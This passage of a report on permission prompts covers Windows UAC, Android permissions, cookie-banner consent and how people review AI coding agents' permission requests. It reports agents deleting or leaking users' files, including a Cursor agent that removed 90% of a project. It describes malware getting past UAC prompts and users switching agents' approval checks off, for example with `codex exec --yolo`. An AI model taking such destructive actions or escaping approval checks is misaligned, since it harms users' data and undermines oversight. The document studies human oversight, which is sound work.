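But the list of the 50 most frequent causes of prompts is good evidence that other companies did change their programs. If people had merely stopped setting up their new computers, prompts from Windows components should have become rarer too. Instead, the number of Windows components on the list rose from 17 to 29, even though Microsoft had removed some of its own prompts in Service Pack 1, so other companies' programs must have dropped off faster. By then, Windows itself caused about 40% of all UAC prompts.

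The pressure on developers probably worked because they had a clear way to avoid the prompts. A program that saved its settings in the user's own folder instead of a system folder no longer needed permission to do so. Customers also knew whom to blame, because the prompt named the program.

From Vista's test versions onwards, customers asked for a list of trusted programs that could skip the prompt, but Microsoft refused in order to keep pressure on developers. Russinovich sympathised with people who had to click through the same request every day, but thought such a list would let developers leave their code unfixed. Letting only administrators edit the list would not have helped, because a program's installer already gets administrator rights once and could use them to add the program. Many AI agents do let users write allow-rules of this kind, which spare users some prompts but also reduce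 the complaints that put pressure on developers.

The gain in security didn't depend on anyone reading the prompts. A program that runs with limited rights gives an attacker less to exploit, and once enough programs can run that way, employers can give their staff standard accounts. So the view that UAC succeeded by changing software is largely right, although Microsoft had no comparison group and also made technical changes that helped old programs run, such as silently redirecting some programs' data from system folders to the user's own folders in Vista.

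This improvement took time and attention that users also needed for other warnings. Some expert users turned UAC off altogether and lost its protection. The improvement also depended on Microsoft controlling the prompts, while other companies could avoid them only by making software that needed fewer rights. The maker of an AI agent often controls both the agent and the prompt, as Microsoft did with its own components, and can get rid of complaints by asking less often.

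### Windows 7 and automatic elevation

Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29 less often Microsoft claims* reported Microsoft's promise to cut prompts by 29%. Microsoft made some of the cuts by requiring administrator rights for fewer tasks. In Windows 7, a standard user could view the firewall settings or refresh the computer's network address without asking for permission. Microsoft also merged some repeated prompts.

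Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a blog post from January 2009, describes four settings that let people choose how often Windows asked:

| Setting | When Windows asks |
|---|---|
| Always notify | Before any system-level change, as in Vista |
| Default | When programs try to make changes, but not when the user changes Windows settings |
| Default without dimming | In the same cases, but on the ordinary desktop |
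| Never notify | Never, because UAC is off |

Microsoft chose the quieter default so that people could concentrate on requests from other companies' software. Windows 7 therefore gave many of its own components administrator rights without a prompt, which Microsoft calls automatic elevation. To qualify, a component had to carry the digital signature used for code that ships with Windows and be in a folder that standard users could not modify. Components that were ordinary programs also had to request automatic elevation, unless they were on a short built-in list.

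Even some genuine Windows programs did not qualify for automatic elevation. Microsoft excluded the command prompt, `cmd.exe`, because it can run any script that another program gives it. If it could elevate itself, a developer could get administrator rights for almost any task by running it through the command prompt. An allow-rule that lets a coding agent run any command beginning with `bash`, a similar program on Macs and Linux, would have the same flaw.

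Critics objected that malicious software could exploit the trusted components. Software with limited rights could insert its own code into Explorer, the Windows file manager, and use Explorer's trusted status to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Windows 7 testers had similar worries. One commenter on the January 2009 post noticed that the test version did not prompt before creating a new administrator, and asked whether software could get past UAC by imitating the user's input.

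This objection is weaker than it sounds because, by Russinovich's own account, malicious software could already get around Vista's prompts. If an installer had no digital signature, the prompt showed only its file name. Malware that was already running could wait for the user to open `Setup.exe`, replace it with a malicious file of the same name, and let the user approve that. It could also trigger a convincing prompt of its own. Microsoft had hoped to make the prompt a security boundary, a barrier that software with limited rights could not get through. It gave up because such a barrier would have been too hard to use and broken too many existing programs.

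Still, letting a program gain administrator rights silently is worse than requiring a click. Home users refused about a tenth of Vista's prompts, and some of those refusals may have stopped something harmful. Microsoft's exemption for its own components reduced interruptions but in some cases removed the chance to refuse. Microsoft did not show that people answered the remaining prompts any better.

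Neither version of UAC would have protected the developer in the cleanup example. Deleting a user's own documents doesn't require administrator permission, so UAC would not have prompted for it. Russinovich points out that malware can steal or delete all of a user's data with only standard rights. UAC's prompts protected the system, but much of what people would most hate to lose was in their own folders.

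### Phones moved the question

Early Android phones asked for permission before installing an app. The user saw a list of everything the app might do, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and had to accept the whole list or go without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

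In 2015, Android 6 began requesting sensitive permissions one at a time while the app was running, and users could refuse one and keep the app. A camera request makes more sense when someone has just pressed a button to take a photograph than in a list seen beforehand, and an unexpected request is easier to notice. The change also put some pressure on developers, since users might refuse a location request that came at a puzzling moment. But requests during use interrupt people more often, and users still can't learn from the prompt what the app will do with the data.

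In 2020, Android 11 began automatically withdrawing an app's sensitive permissions if the user had not used the app for a few months. The app has to request them again when it next needs them. This limits the harm from a careless approval without requiring the user to remember it. UAC's approvals ended even sooner, when the program stopped running.

### Administrator Protection

In 2026, Microsoft reversed its decision to allow automatic elevation. Administrator Protection, a new Windows 11 feature, requires the user to authorise every administrative operation, including those by Windows components. Users confirm with Windows Hello, a sign-in system that accepts a face, fingerprint or PIN.

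The more important change happens after the user agrees. Under UAC, a program with administrator rights still shared many settings with the user's ordinary programs, and malware could change those settings to take control of the program. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) explains that Windows now runs the approved program through a hidden, separate account and removes the program's administrator rights when it closes. This should make it much harder for malware in the user's own account to interfere. The identity check also stops a passer-by from approving a request on an unlocked computer. But it doesn't help the owner tell a safe installer from a malicious one, and a glance at the camera could become as automatic as a click.

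Microsoft first listed Administrator Protection in an October 2025 update. Three weeks later it postponed the feature, and the change log in *October 28, 2025—KB5067036 (OS Builds 26200.7019 and 26100.7019) Preview* (2025) gives no reason. The gradual release began with *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), which leaves the feature off by default and describes it as not formally a security boundary. Microsoft had earlier called it a new security boundary, and Brink's tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, still includes that description.

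Guidance for developers, copied to a Windows forum as *MSBuild 2025*, warned that users might see more prompts without automatic elevation. In the discussion under Brink's tutorial, people with the feature switched on were already reporting prompts from AMD, Logitech and Intel software. One concluded that AMD and Logitech would have to update their programs, while another complained that Windows had switched the feature on without warning and went back to UAC. Such prompts put the same pressure on developers to change their software as Vista's did, but that pressure will stay weak while most computers have the feature switched off.

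The August update also introduced a way to run coding agents inside a container, where a policy limits which files, network connections and other parts of the system they can reach. If the policy kept the agent out of the user's home folder, the last item in the cleanup command would do no damage there, even if the developer approved the command without looking.

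## What have cookie banners done to consent?

Microsoft controlled the permission prompts in Windows, so it could cut them when customers complained. No single company controls cookie banners, because each website shows its own. The banners ask visitors to accept cookies, which are small files that a site stores in their browser and that advertisers use to track them across websites. European law requires consent for this tracking, but experiments suggest that many of the clicks recorded as consent depend more on the banner's design than on what the visitor wants.

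### What the law requires

Two EU laws produced the banners. Since an amendment in 2009, the ePrivacy Directive has required websites to inform visitors and get their consent before storing or reading anything on their device that isn't strictly necessary. Websites therefore need consent for targeted advertising cookies, but not for a cookie that stores the contents of a shopping cart. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires this consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

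*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains what the GDPR's requirements for consent mean for a cookie banner. Consent is freely given only if refusing is as easy as accepting. Specific consent must cover a stated purpose, so a site may offer an "accept all" button only if visitors can also choose purposes one by one. For consent to be informed, the site must name every organisation that will process the visitor's data. Unambiguous consent takes a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, so scrolling or leaving a box ticked doesn't count. The site must also be able to prove that it has valid consent.

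These rules make sense for a single website, but they apply to each website separately. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of popular European websites showed a cookie notice after the GDPR took effect, up from 46% in January 2018. At that rate, someone who opens ten unfamiliar sites a week would see more than 300 banners a year. Sites usually store the answer in the browser, so people who regularly delete their cookies to protect their privacy have to answer the same banners again.

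People don't have time to read cookie banners properly. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 websites popular in Britain in September 2019. Among those that listed the companies receiving visitors' data, the median site listed 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. If every banner were that long, reading 300 would take 160 hours, or four working weeks, so by Herley's reasoning almost nobody should try.

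### The licence-agreement reflex

Software licences taught people to click "accept" long before cookie banners became common. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* found that about 2,500 people installing consumer software spent a median of six seconds on the licence page. At most 8% could have read the whole agreement, assuming that takes at least two minutes. Since the software would not load unless they accepted, they had little reason to read the agreement.

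In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested whether this habit carries over to requests that people are free to refuse. They showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying features such as how politely it asked and whether the button text suggested a voluntary decision. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Sauro quotes the paper as finding that more than half of users took less than eight seconds, too little time to read the notice.

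Polite wording and buttons that suggested a free choice each reduced acceptance. The effect of politeness is surprising because social psychologists had found that people agree to polite requests more often. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness did help slightly, but that it also stopped the request from looking like a licence agreement, which people accept without thinking, and that this second effect was larger.

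This is good evidence of a reflex, especially since people who install a privacy tool presumably care about their data more than most. It is weaker evidence that repetition caused it, because the experiment varied the dialog and not how many licence agreements people had already seen. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation, since some people may have refused because a button that pointed out the choice made them realise they could.

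A later experiment on cookie banners, reported in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl et al., 2021), found similar behaviour. Most participants said they had not read the requests properly or thought much about their decision, yet the majority agreed to every request. Graßl and colleagues suggest that everyday life conditions people to agree. Unexpectedly, participants also felt slightly more in control when the banner made refusing harder. Graßl and colleagues want more evidence before interpreting this, but it is a reason not to judge a banner by asking people whether they felt in control.

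### How the design changes the answer

Utz and colleagues tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. The first of their three experiments varied only the notice's position. A notice in the bottom left corner drew responses from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 9.6% for a bar at the bottom of the screen and 2.9% for a bar at the top. The researchers attribute this to the lower-left notice being more likely to cover the text people want to read.

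Many people seem to have clicked on cookie notices just to get rid of them. Of 61 survey respondents who had clicked on a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them and 13 said they did so out of habit (they could give several reasons). The survey is only a rough guide because very few visitors took part.

In the second experiment, some visitors saw a notice with a box for each category of cookie. The boxes were either all ticked in advance or all empty, except for the one for strictly necessary cookies, which nobody could untick. The researchers compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies notices to other websites. The table shows how many people accepted everything, as a share of those who either accepted or declined everything:

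| | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

On the German website, visitors received the versions in rotation, so the two groups should have held similar opinions about cookies. If they had all acted on those opinions, the two percentages would be about equal. The 83-point gap means that roughly five out of six of these visitors would have ended up with whichever answer the website had filled in. The Cookiebot comparison is less reliable, because those websites chose their own settings and may have had different kinds of visitors.

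Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of removing the "reject all" button from the first screen. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed a consent notice at every fourth new address, roughly as often as Europeans saw real ones. Each person answered 32 notices in eight designs. Removing the button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for notices that blocked the page and 23 points for banners that did not. People could still refuse on the second screen, but in 93% of all interactions they never went past the first.

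Google used the same method for the opposite purpose when it hid the link for bypassing Chrome's certificate warning behind an extra click. Designers can therefore use an extra click to protect people or to exploit them, depending on which choice they put behind it.

Forty people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the blocking pop-ups runs from 15 to 29 points. Most participants were young and university-educated, and the researchers recruited them mainly through a computer science department's mailing list, so they probably understood the pop-ups better than most people do. Even so, they consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of their 1,280 answers, and that is the kind of specific choice the GDPR calls for.

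Highlighting the option to decline can also change people's answers, as Bielova, Hary and colleagues (2024) found in an experiment with 3,947 people in France. But in *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the banners people saw as they browsed, and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to. Some may not have minded the tracking, and others may have clicked "accept" out of habit.

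### Why fewer banners would solve only half the problem

Consent can be meaningless because people are tired of being asked or because the website profits from a "yes" and designs its banner to get one. These problems are separate. People would still tire of frequent banners if every one were fair, and manipulative design would be a problem even if people saw only one banner a year.

The two also make each other worse. A tired person presses whichever button removes the banner fastest, and the website's designers decide what that button does. Visitors to the German website had presumably seen many banners elsewhere, which may be one reason the ticked boxes had such a large effect.

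Suppose a new law cut the number of banners someone sees from 300 a year to 30, but all 30 still hid the "reject all" button. The person would save a lot of time, but if hiding the button still raised acceptance by 22 percentage points, about seven of the 30 banners would record a "yes" that the person would not have given had the button been visible. The number might be lower, since people who see fewer banners may read them more carefully. Windows Vista gives little reason to expect this, because home users approved a slightly larger share of its prompts after they became rarer.

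A website can get more people to consent by repeating the question. It can remember a "yes" for months but ask again on the next visit after a "no". A visitor with a one in five chance of accepting each time has a 67% chance of accepting by the fifth visit (1 − 0.8⁵). People with firm objections will keep refusing, but anyone else who accepts once, even carelessly, may not be asked again for months.

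### What a recorded click proves

Companies can present clicks like these as evidence of people's wishes. Nouwens and colleagues mention a report by Quantcast, a large supplier of consent pop-ups, that over 90% of a billion users had consented to data processing. Yet only 26% of the 279 Quantcast websites they checked met three minimum conditions: consent had to be explicit, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting it, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. The rate was even lower for the other suppliers, and 11.8% across all 680 websites.

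A log can prove that someone pressed a button at a certain time, but not that they understood the question or would have given the same answer if the buttons had been swapped. Researchers can test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the default, and seeing whether the answers change, as they did almost completely on the German website.

An AI agent's approval log has the same weakness. If the developer in the cleanup example approves the command that deletes their home directory, the log will show who approved it and when. The agent's maker could use the log to argue that the deletion was the developer's decision, even if the developer never noticed the last item in the command.

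### The plan to replace the banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have exempted more low-risk cookies from consent. According to the law firm Freshfields, websites would also have had to let people refuse with a single click, and to wait six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. People could have set their preferences once in the browser, which would have sent those preferences to each website automatically. Websites would have had to obey them, with an exemption for media organisations.

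The browser setting was the most important part because it addressed both causes of empty consent. People would have answered once instead of hundreds of times, and websites that profit from a "yes" would no longer have controlled how the question was asked. An earlier browser signal called Do Not Track failed because websites didn't have to respect it. Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design, summarises a model by Farronato and colleagues in which people are better off choosing once in the browser than separately on each site, mainly because it saves time. In the same model, the better default is to accept cookies for people who ignore a banner, which the GDPR doesn't allow.

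In a joint position published by the Polish employers' organisation Lewiatan (2026), business groups supported reducing "cookie fatigue" but objected to consent through a browser setting, which they called technically outdated and legally inconsistent. They have a point about the law, because consent must be "specific" and one answer for the whole web hardly is. Letting people set different preferences for different companies and purposes might solve this. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition of 19 groups wanted binding signals of this kind.

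The think tank Bruegel warned that companies might interpret the exemptions too broadly. They would then show fewer banners because they were tracking more people without asking. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed moving cookie rules from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. In The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*, Mozilla's head of EU policy regretted that the Commission had not assessed the plan's effects more broadly.

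The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and rejected the browser setting. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) had reported in June that the Council wanted to delete it after intensive lobbying. Germany and France were among those opposing the Commission's approach, warning that it could harm the European economy. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany still voted against the Council's final text, along with Austria and Estonia.

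The Council would keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and exempt six purposes from consent. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these include measuring advertisements that depend only on the page a person is reading. After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again. The visitor with a one in five chance of accepting each request could then get three requests in a year and would have a 49% chance of accepting at least once. Under the Commission's six-month limit, the visitor could get two requests and would have a 36% chance. Either limit is much better than a new request on every visit.

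The Council's version would remove some banners but still let websites design the rest. The GDPR already requires websites to make refusing as easy as accepting, so better enforcement could fix part of the design problem without a new law. In 2019, only 12.6% of the websites that Nouwens and colleagues examined had a "reject all" button as easy to reach as "accept all".

None of these changes is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. Parliament could still try to restore the browser setting. But the Commission's proposal allowed up to 24 months for the setting to take effect, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, so Europeans might still be answering cookie banners in 2029.

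## How carefully do people review AI agents' requests?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and reported 97% in August. Researchers can't infer much about users' attention from an approval rate unless they also know which requests the users should have refused.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

At that rate, Claude Code's users refuse about 30 requests in a thousand. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, they must refuse most of the 30 for other reasons, such as a command being pointless or slow.

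Nobody knows how many requests are dangerous, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea. Anthropic had its own model classify almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and the user presumably wanted many of those. Someone who refused every irreversible action could still approve 99.2% of all actions.

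The rise from 93% to 97% means the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. The product was also growing fast, so its users in August were not the same group as in March.

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than permission requests. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. There may be several good ways to do a job, and once a user has accepted one, most of its steps should be acceptable too.

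### The price of reading every request

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most of its commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's use in April. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7.

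A person doing the same job would have read about 103 requests for each refusal. The time this takes depends on how fast people read. The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about 8 seconds per prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median of 16.3 seconds when people saw only a short description of the action. The median was 38.6 seconds when they also saw its exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. At those speeds, the 720 requests would take:

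| Time per request | All 720 requests | Per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1.6 hours | 14 minutes |
| 16.3 seconds | 3.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 38.6 seconds | 7.7 hours | 66 minutes |

Without the sandbox, a person would have to review all 10,000 actions. At 16.3 seconds each, that would take 45 hours of reading, or more than six hours for each action refused.

By Herley's reasoning, reading for 28 minutes per refusal is worthwhile if the refused actions would have lost people more than 28 minutes each on average. That is easy to believe if one of them would have deleted a database, but a refusal doesn't prove that the action was dangerous. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who may have wanted the action.

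Some of the refusals may have been mistakes. Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, about three of OpenAI's seven refusals would be false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues tried their reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and it accepted 99.1%. In the remaining 0.9%, either the reviewer was too strict or a person had approved something they shouldn't have, and the percentage doesn't show which.

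### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the most direct test of human reviewers when it announced that its automated reviewer would become the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

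Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the whole table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

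Testers would have added little as a backup to the automated reviewer. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because these were also harder for people to recognise. If the testers had checked every command too, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

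The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat. Even 5% may overstate how well the testers recognized the dangerous command. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all permission requests. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, those who had already seen 50 prompts could hardly tell the dangerous command from the rest.

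The decline during the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If testers had kept up the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Repetition may have caused more misses than that if the first few prompts were enough to dull people's attention, or if testers arrived with habits from earlier work. But many testers may have missed commands because they never knew what the commands would do.

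Repetition also may not have caused the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compared people who saw it early with people who saw it late and could not show whether any individual got worse. Someone who approves every prompt immediately gets through more of them in the same time than someone who reads them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Placing the command at random would not fully solve this, because a tester with a short session could never see a late one. A better design would show each person several dangerous commands, though they might become suspicious after the first.

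The test setting probably made people seem less careful than they are. A command that wipes a disposable test environment does the tester no harm, and a paid tester has a reason to finish the job. People in the older browser experiments gave similar reasons for clicking through warnings in a laboratory. Neither reason applied to the automated reviewer. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

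Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, so its choice of comparison group matters, though this is no reason to doubt the counts. In March it had tested the automated reviewer on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, some of which the employees had refused, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. Anthropic said then that the switch was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment shows that the reviewer does much better than hired testers, but not how it would compare with a careful developer working on their own project.

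Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, in some of the manual sessions, the harmful action may have run without a prompt because the user had written a rule allowing it.

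### Users who turn the questions off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow programs such as Python to run any script, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off entirely.

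Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent with no restrictions.

A user can grant an agent broad permission with one click. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asked for approval to replace a word in a single file. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can also rewrite other files.

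Zhong and colleagues think the way users reviewed actions contributed to the harm in 105 of their 290 reports of damaged or leaked files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including a few of the same reports, an approval prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

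These rules keep repeated requests out of the approval rate, much like a browser that remembers exceptions. The remaining requests should be less routine on average, so a 97% approval rate for them is somewhat more worrying than the same rate for everything the agent does. The rate also leaves out the people who review least, those who have switched off every prompt.

According to Anthropic, experienced users are more likely to approve all of an agent's actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions do so in about 20% of them, and people with around 750 do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Newcomers check each step beforehand and have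 little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and it is the best evidence that people who stop approving individual actions haven't all stopped paying attention. It is much weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can save an hour of work in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop `rm -rf`, which can finish before the user has read the line.

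The comparison has the same weakness as the one between long and short sessions in the planted-command experiment. People who dislike the agent presumably stop using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the beginning.

### Seven months of code review

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether reviewers change. Yu and colleagues did this with 400 reviewers of AI agents' code, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code dropped from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

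Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and adjusted their trust. They may have thought as hard as before but approved more because their backlog was growing. Or they may have started approving by reflex. Yu and colleagues favour the reflex explanation, with workload making the problem worse, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as thoroughly.

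That argument is weak. People normally check something less when they have good reason to trust it, and saving that effort is much of the point of trust. Better code would also attract fewer comments because reviewers would find fewer faults. The data contain no measure of code quality, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a crucial gap.

Approval depended on how many agent submissions the person had already reviewed, and the date of the review made almost no difference. This is evidence against better agents being the whole explanation, because approval should then have depended on the date. The submissions didn't get smaller either. But a team may also learn over time which tasks to give an agent, and the agent's code would then get better as the team's reviewers gained experience.

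Whatever the cause, these reviewers approved only 42% of changes even in the last tenth of their reviews. Code review should be easier to do carefully than answering permission prompts, because reviewers can look at a finished change when it suits them and the agent isn't stuck waiting for a click. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which would be far too long for a request to run a test.

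### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues surveyed developers about how carefully they review agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

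The interviews suggest several reasons for this, including habituation, overload and tiredness. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". The same developer also said there were too many to go through. Another read each request before deciding and found it exhausting. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

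In the survey, 76.6% of developers also said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, a high approval rate for routine requests is not a concern, because a developer could approve file searches with little thought and still examine a deletion carefully.

But people don't always do what they say they will. Before Yan's experiment, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. During the experiment, some of those who wrote their own rules were asked to approve actions they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of 56. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share of developers who have become less careful is higher than a third, since few people like to admit it. They also found many of their respondents through professional contacts and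 online groups about AI agents. The survey is better evidence of what developers think they should check than of the problems they actually catch.

Even an attentive reader may misjudge a request. One interviewee said they had approved an action expecting it to do one thing, but that the agent then did something else.

### Why some groups caught so much more

Three experiments measured how often people approved actions that they should have refused, and the results range from 40% to 86%:

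| Experiment | Unsafe actions approved | Unsafe share of requests | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86% (910 of 1,053) | One per session | 1,053 paid testers |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55% (66 of 120) | 6 of 12 | 20 unpaid volunteers |
| Yan, per-action approval | 40% (96 of 238) | 7 of 18 | 34 paid people from outside the software industry |

The rarity of dangerous prompts is an obvious explanation for Anthropic's result, given the prevalence effect. A tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts had little reason to expect a dangerous one, while in the other two experiments one in every two or three requests was unsafe. But rarity can't explain the difference between those two experiments. Unsafe requests were more common in Hossain and colleagues' experiment than in Yan's, yet people approved more of them.

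The type of unsafe action probably accounts for much of that difference. In two-thirds of Hossain and colleagues' unsafe requests, nothing was wrong with the action by itself. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send that. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction. The conventional prompt showed neither the file's history nor the original instruction, so reading it more slowly would not have helped. Yan's participants did better in about half the time per prompt.

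Yan's participants could usually judge an action from its description, but their approval rates varied widely between actions. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Both actions went beyond the task, but few people would mind the phone call, and excluding it lowers the overall share of unsafe approvals from 40% to 32%. About a third of participants approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which is closer to what "unsafe" suggests.

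In both of the smaller experiments, people approved more than 90% of the legitimate requests, so they weren't refusing at random. Both groups were small. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people answer 6 unsafe requests each, so a few unusually trusting volunteers could have moved the result by several percentage points.

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of rarity by varying only the share of unsafe requests shown to similar people. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying that share because they expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare. Unsafe requests are probably rarer in everyday work than in any of these experiments, which should make people miss a higher proportion of them. But people at work also risk losing their own files, unlike the participants in these experiments, and that may make them more careful.

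## How does approving an agent's action differ from heeding a warning?

Few experiments have yet studied agent approvals, and most of their sessions were short. Designers of approval prompts therefore have to rely partly on older research on warnings. How well that research applies depends on how similar the two tasks are, and they differ in at least eight ways. Some of the differences suggest that the older findings are too pessimistic for agent approvals, while others suggest that the problem with agents is worse or has a different cause.

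### A prompt that carries no evidence

A warning from the 99% detector in the earlier example raises the odds of danger 99-fold. A per-action prompt appears for every action, so it doesn't change the odds, and the user has to look for evidence of danger in the action itself.

This changes which parts of the older research apply. A prompt such as "Allow this command?" doesn't signal a problem, so it can't be a false alarm in the way a certificate warning can, and the cry-wolf effect doesn't describe its effect on the reader well. Habituation and the prevalence effect don't depend on such a signal and should apply in full. Windows Vista's prompts and cookie banners, which also appeared for a whole class of events, are better guides than malware warnings. This comparison counts against per-action approval, because people heeded malware warnings most of the time but approved about nine in ten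 of Vista's requests.

Some agents' prompts are evidence that an action may be risky. Codex asks only about actions outside its sandbox. Cursor has an automated reviewer that blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and only about 7% of chats in that mode have any interruptions. A prompt that appears this rarely, and for a reason, is much more like a warning, so the research on false alarms is relevant to it.

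### Refusing is harder than leaving a page

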